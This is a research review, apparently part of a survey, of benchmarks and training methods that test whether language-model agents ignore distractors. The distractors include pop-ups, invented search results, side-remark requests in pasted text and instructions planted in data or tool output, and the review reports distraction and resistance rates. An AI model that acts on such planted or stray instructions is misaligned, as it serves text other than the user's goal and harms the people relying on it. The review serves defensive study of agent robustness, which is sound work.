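*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The test used 1,198 simulated screenshots, each with a goal for the agent and something that might distract it. In these scenarios, neither the user nor the website was malicious.

| Screen | Distractor | Correct action | Screenshots |
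|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | An offer, alert or form that covers part of a shop's homepage | Close or decline it | 662 |
| Search | An invented result among real ones | Click on a real result | 250 |
| Recommendations | An invented product among real ones | Choose a real product | 176 |
| Chat | Messages that explain how to do something else | Click the button that serves the user's goal | 110 |

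In one example, the user wants an iPhone 11 in the shopping cart, and a pop-up offers a discounted Samsung phone with its own "Add to Cart" button.

Pop-ups don't quite fit the definition of a distractor, because they change the correct next action even though the goal stays the same. The agent has to close the window before it can do anything else. When GPT-4o had to list the clickable elements before choosing one, it often failed to close the pop-up and tried to click on things underneath it. Its rate of correct actions fell from 87% to 38%.

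The measure of faithfulness counts an action as correct if it serves the user's goal, distracted if it follows the distractor, and invalid if it matches nothing available on the screen. Counting invalid actions separately matters because an agent that can't read the screen will rarely follow a distractor either. On average across the four kinds of screen, SeeClick, a model trained to operate interfaces, had the lowest rate of distracted actions (6.8%), but 47% of its actions were invalid. GPT-4o was distracted in 9.1% of cases and correct in 74.3%.

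To find out whether poor perception was to blame, Ma and colleagues gave the agents a written list of the available actions without marking which were right. These are the results for four of the ten models on pop-ups:

| Model | Correct, screenshot only | Distracted, screenshot only | Correct, with list | Distracted, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 6.5% | 73.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 21.7% |
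| MiniCPM | 14.6% | 27.9% | 52.0% | 47.7% |
| SeeClick | 6.6% | 2.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% |

The list nearly eliminated invalid actions for most of these four models, but all four followed the pop-up more often. Part of that increase comes from the drop in invalid actions, because an agent must be able to name a button before it can choose the wrong one. Among actions that were either correct or distracted, the distracted share rose from 7% to 26% for GPT-4o but fell from 66% to 48% for MiniCPM. It rose for five of the ten models and fell for the other five. Better perception therefore didn't eliminate distraction, but the results don't show that it generally makes agents easier to distract. The models are also more than two years old.

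### Reading the page as text

Pop-ups did much less harm in *MIRAGE-Bench*, where Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted them into the accessibility tree and then asked each model for its next action. The accessibility tree is a text outline of the buttons, links and other elements on a page, and the agents read it as their view of the screen. Eleven of the 13 models acted unfaithfully in at most 2.1% of cases. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15.0%.

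Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing the form in which agents observe a page may reduce some of these risks. That is plausible, but the pop-ups and tasks also differed from those in the earlier study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested in both studies, and its rate was only modestly lower with the accessibility tree (8.2%) than with screenshots (11.9%). The earlier study's written lists of actions were also text, and they didn't protect the agents. A fairer test would show the same pop-ups to the same model in both forms.

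Results with newer models also give reason for doubt. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. They added 42 kinds of everyday interference to websites and phone apps, including pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. The interference reduced the number of tasks each agent completed by 14% to 79%. Agents that read a structured description of the page were not consistently more resistant. Two phone agents running on the same model each completed 14 of 35 tasks without interference. With interference, one completed 9 and the other 3, so the software around a model can matter a great deal.

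None of these agents had trained on the interference. *ENVS* (2026) describes a benchmark, OSWorld-Noisy, that would allow a proper test of such training. Its 153 programs generate interruptions on a desktop computer, such as notifications, dialog boxes and another user working in a different application. Of these, 129 are available for training and 24 are reserved for testing. This is a held-out-family test only if the 24 differ enough from the training programs, and a new kind of notification may look much like the old ones.

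### Notes that read like commands

Pasted text can also contain requests. Suppose a user asks a model to extract the names, places and times from an incident report, and the report ends with comments between colleagues. One colleague asks for lines of at most 15 characters, another wants Python code to follow a style guide, and a manager wants a numbered list for a weekly summary. The model should extract the information and not act on the requests in the comments.

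This example comes from DistractionIF, a benchmark that Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built as follows:

1. They choose one of 13 tasks, such as translating, polishing or extracting information.
2. They draw three distracting requests from a pool of about 40, which covers format, length, style, language and content.
3. Gemini 3 Pro writes a realistic text with the three requests worked in as side remarks, notes or leftover system messages.
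4. The main instruction appears in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

A response passes only if it completes the task, ignores all three requests and has the right format. Even a model that ignores each request 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass at most 0.9³ = 73% of the tests.

Larger models often did worse. Among Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). If the requests caused all the failures, and did so independently of each other, the smallest model ignored each request about 87% of the time and the largest about 72%. Reasoning before answering made small and medium models worse but helped the largest ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did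 better than the open models, though neither was fully resistant.

Su and colleagues believe that larger models are more inclined to find a purpose in stray remarks. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely, and calculated

margin = perplexity of a distracted answer / perplexity of a correct answer

The margin fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for one with 32 billion parameters, so the larger model assigned the distracted answers a higher probability relative to the correct ones. However, all the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model. Larger Qwen3 models may write more like it than smaller ones do, which would lower their margin even if they were no easier to distract.

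They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 new examples, using the share of the five criteria that a response met as the reward. The pass rates were:

| Position of the main instruction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the text | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| System prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The largest gain, reported as 15.5%, is 15.5 percentage points. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly, so the model didn't become resistant by ignoring instructions altogether.

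All the training examples had the main instruction in the same message as the text, so the other two positions were new at test time. The same program generated the distracting requests from the same pool for both training and testing, which makes this an in-family test, like most of the experiments with documents and faulty tools. It also had no control trained on the same tasks without distractors. The model may have learned only to ignore formatting requests in side remarks, rather than a broader rule about whose instructions to follow.

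### Naming the instruction to follow

LLMON, a method introduced in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026), makes such a rule explicit. It gives every instruction and every piece of data in the input its own label. A specially marked block specifies the one instruction to carry out and the data to use. The model should treat everything else as material to read or ignore, however it is worded.

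Training adds one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to an example, but leaves the block and the correct output unchanged. One prompt contains instructions to summarize, count words and translate, along with two passages. The block names the counting instruction and one passage, so the correct output is that passage's word count.

The competing instructions come from the same pool as the real ones. "Translate this" may be the right instruction in one example and a decoy in the next, so its wording is almost no help in deciding whether to follow it. If every instruction is equally likely to be the right one, a model that uses only the wording will choose correctly a quarter of the time when there are three decoys. To do better, it has to use the block. In DistractionIF, by contrast, the main tasks and the distracting requests come from separate pools,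 so a model can learn to recognize the distractors by the kind of request.

Shbita and colleagues trained two of IBM's Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples, about 133,000 of them with added decoys. Average performance on ordinary tasks stayed the same for the smaller model and fell by 1.4 points for the larger one. They also measured attention in the smaller model on prompts with decoys. At one of the later layers, 87% of its attention to instructions went to the correct one, compared with 38% in a model trained on the ordinary chat format.

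That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because both models received prompts with LLMON's markers and the ordinary model had never learned what they mean. Attention is also an imperfect guide to how a model uses information, as Shbita and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report how often either model followed the right instruction on these prompts, which would be the most direct measure of resistance to harmless decoys.

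### Does a rule about authority carry over?

A model that has learned to follow only the named instruction should resist new wordings and new kinds of request, because the rule doesn't refer to their content. The closest test in the LLMON experiments used instructions planted in the data. The smaller model resisted 90.3% of them when the test material resembled its training data and 79.0% when it didn't. The larger model resisted 83.6% and 75.9%. Since the ordinary models resisted less than 3% on average, most of the improvement remained on unfamiliar material. Random variation doesn't test a model against an adversary who adapts to it, so these figures are weak evidence of security.

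*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test of whether the rule generalizes. An instruction hierarchy ranks who can overrule whom, usually with the system prompt above the user and the user above text from tools. The researchers wrote 99 simple text-processing instructions, such as reversing the text or removing its vowels. They put one in the system prompt and another in the user's message, so that each instruction applied to the message containing the other.

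Suppose the system prompt asks for the user's message in capitals, and the user's message asks for the system prompt backwards. The model should put the user's request in capitals instead of carrying it out. Nearly every pair of instructions also appears with the roles swapped, so here too the model can't tell from the wording which one to follow.

They trained two models on 9,544 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. They then used four benchmarks with other tasks, including searching for products, analysing software and following the rules of a game. Some tests were in other languages, and some put the distracting request in a tool's output. For each test, they calculated

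conflict resistance = score with a conflicting request / score without one

which is 1 minus the relative loss. On average it rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance without conflicts barely changed, rising by 1.7 points for Qwen and falling by 1.1 for Gemma.

In one test, Qwen had to translate French into Korean, and the text contained a question about a biology experiment. Before training, Qwen answered the question in Korean. Afterwards, it translated the question along with everything else. The training didn't involve translation, biology or tools, so Qwen had learned something much broader than a list of requests to ignore.

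The model could still have learned a narrower rule than one about authority. In training, the instruction to follow was always in the first message, so a model that learned to follow the earlier message would do equally well. That rule also works in many ordinary tests, where the user's request comes before a tool's output, but it would fail when a user changes a request after reading the output. Tests that vary the order of messages independently of their authority would distinguish the two rules.

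The variety of conflicts in training also seems to matter. Adding the text-processing pairs to 6,306 examples of other conflicts raised conflict resistance by a further 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. This also made the training set two and a half times as large, which may explain part of the gain. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a larger commercial model, GPT-5-Mini, on conflicts between instructions. Its average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 benchmarks, only some of which resembled the training data.

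Other results suggest that a model can learn a broad rule and still miss a finer distinction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares training with three and with five levels of authority. With three levels, the model learned a general rule about when to refuse, but it didn't learn to separate instructions from data. The model carried out instructions hidden in the data in 93.6% of responses after SFT alone, and in 13.9% after DPO was added.

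*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model which represents instructions and data in the same way can partly distinguish them in its middle layers but can't maintain the separation up to its output. Its measurements come from an ordinary Llama model without special training. In the LLMON model, attention to the right instruction also dropped sharply at the last layer, to 28%, yet the model still resisted most planted instructions. Partial separation may therefore be enough in many cases, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule.

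Ma and colleagues had already tested whether teaching a model which instruction has authority helps it ignore distractions on a screen. They gave Llama-3.1-8B three unrelated instructions at a time, marked one with a special tag, and used DPO to train it to answer only that one. On new examples, it chose the right instruction 96.5% of the time. They then tagged the user's goal in the tests with chats and pop-ups, using text descriptions of both. On chats, correct actions rose from 31.8% to 40.9%, and distracted ones fell from 61.8% to 53.6%. On pop-ups, correct actions barely changed (37.0% to 37.3%), and distracted ones rose slightly (54.3% to 55.7%).

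The difference makes sense because the right button in a chat is usually the one that matches the user's goal, so paying more attention to the goal helps. Closing a pop-up has no obvious connection with buying a phone, so the agent also has to recognize that the window is in the way. A rule about whose instructions to follow doesn't help much with an invented search result or an irrelevant number in an arithmetic problem either, because neither is an instruction, and the model still has to work out what is relevant.
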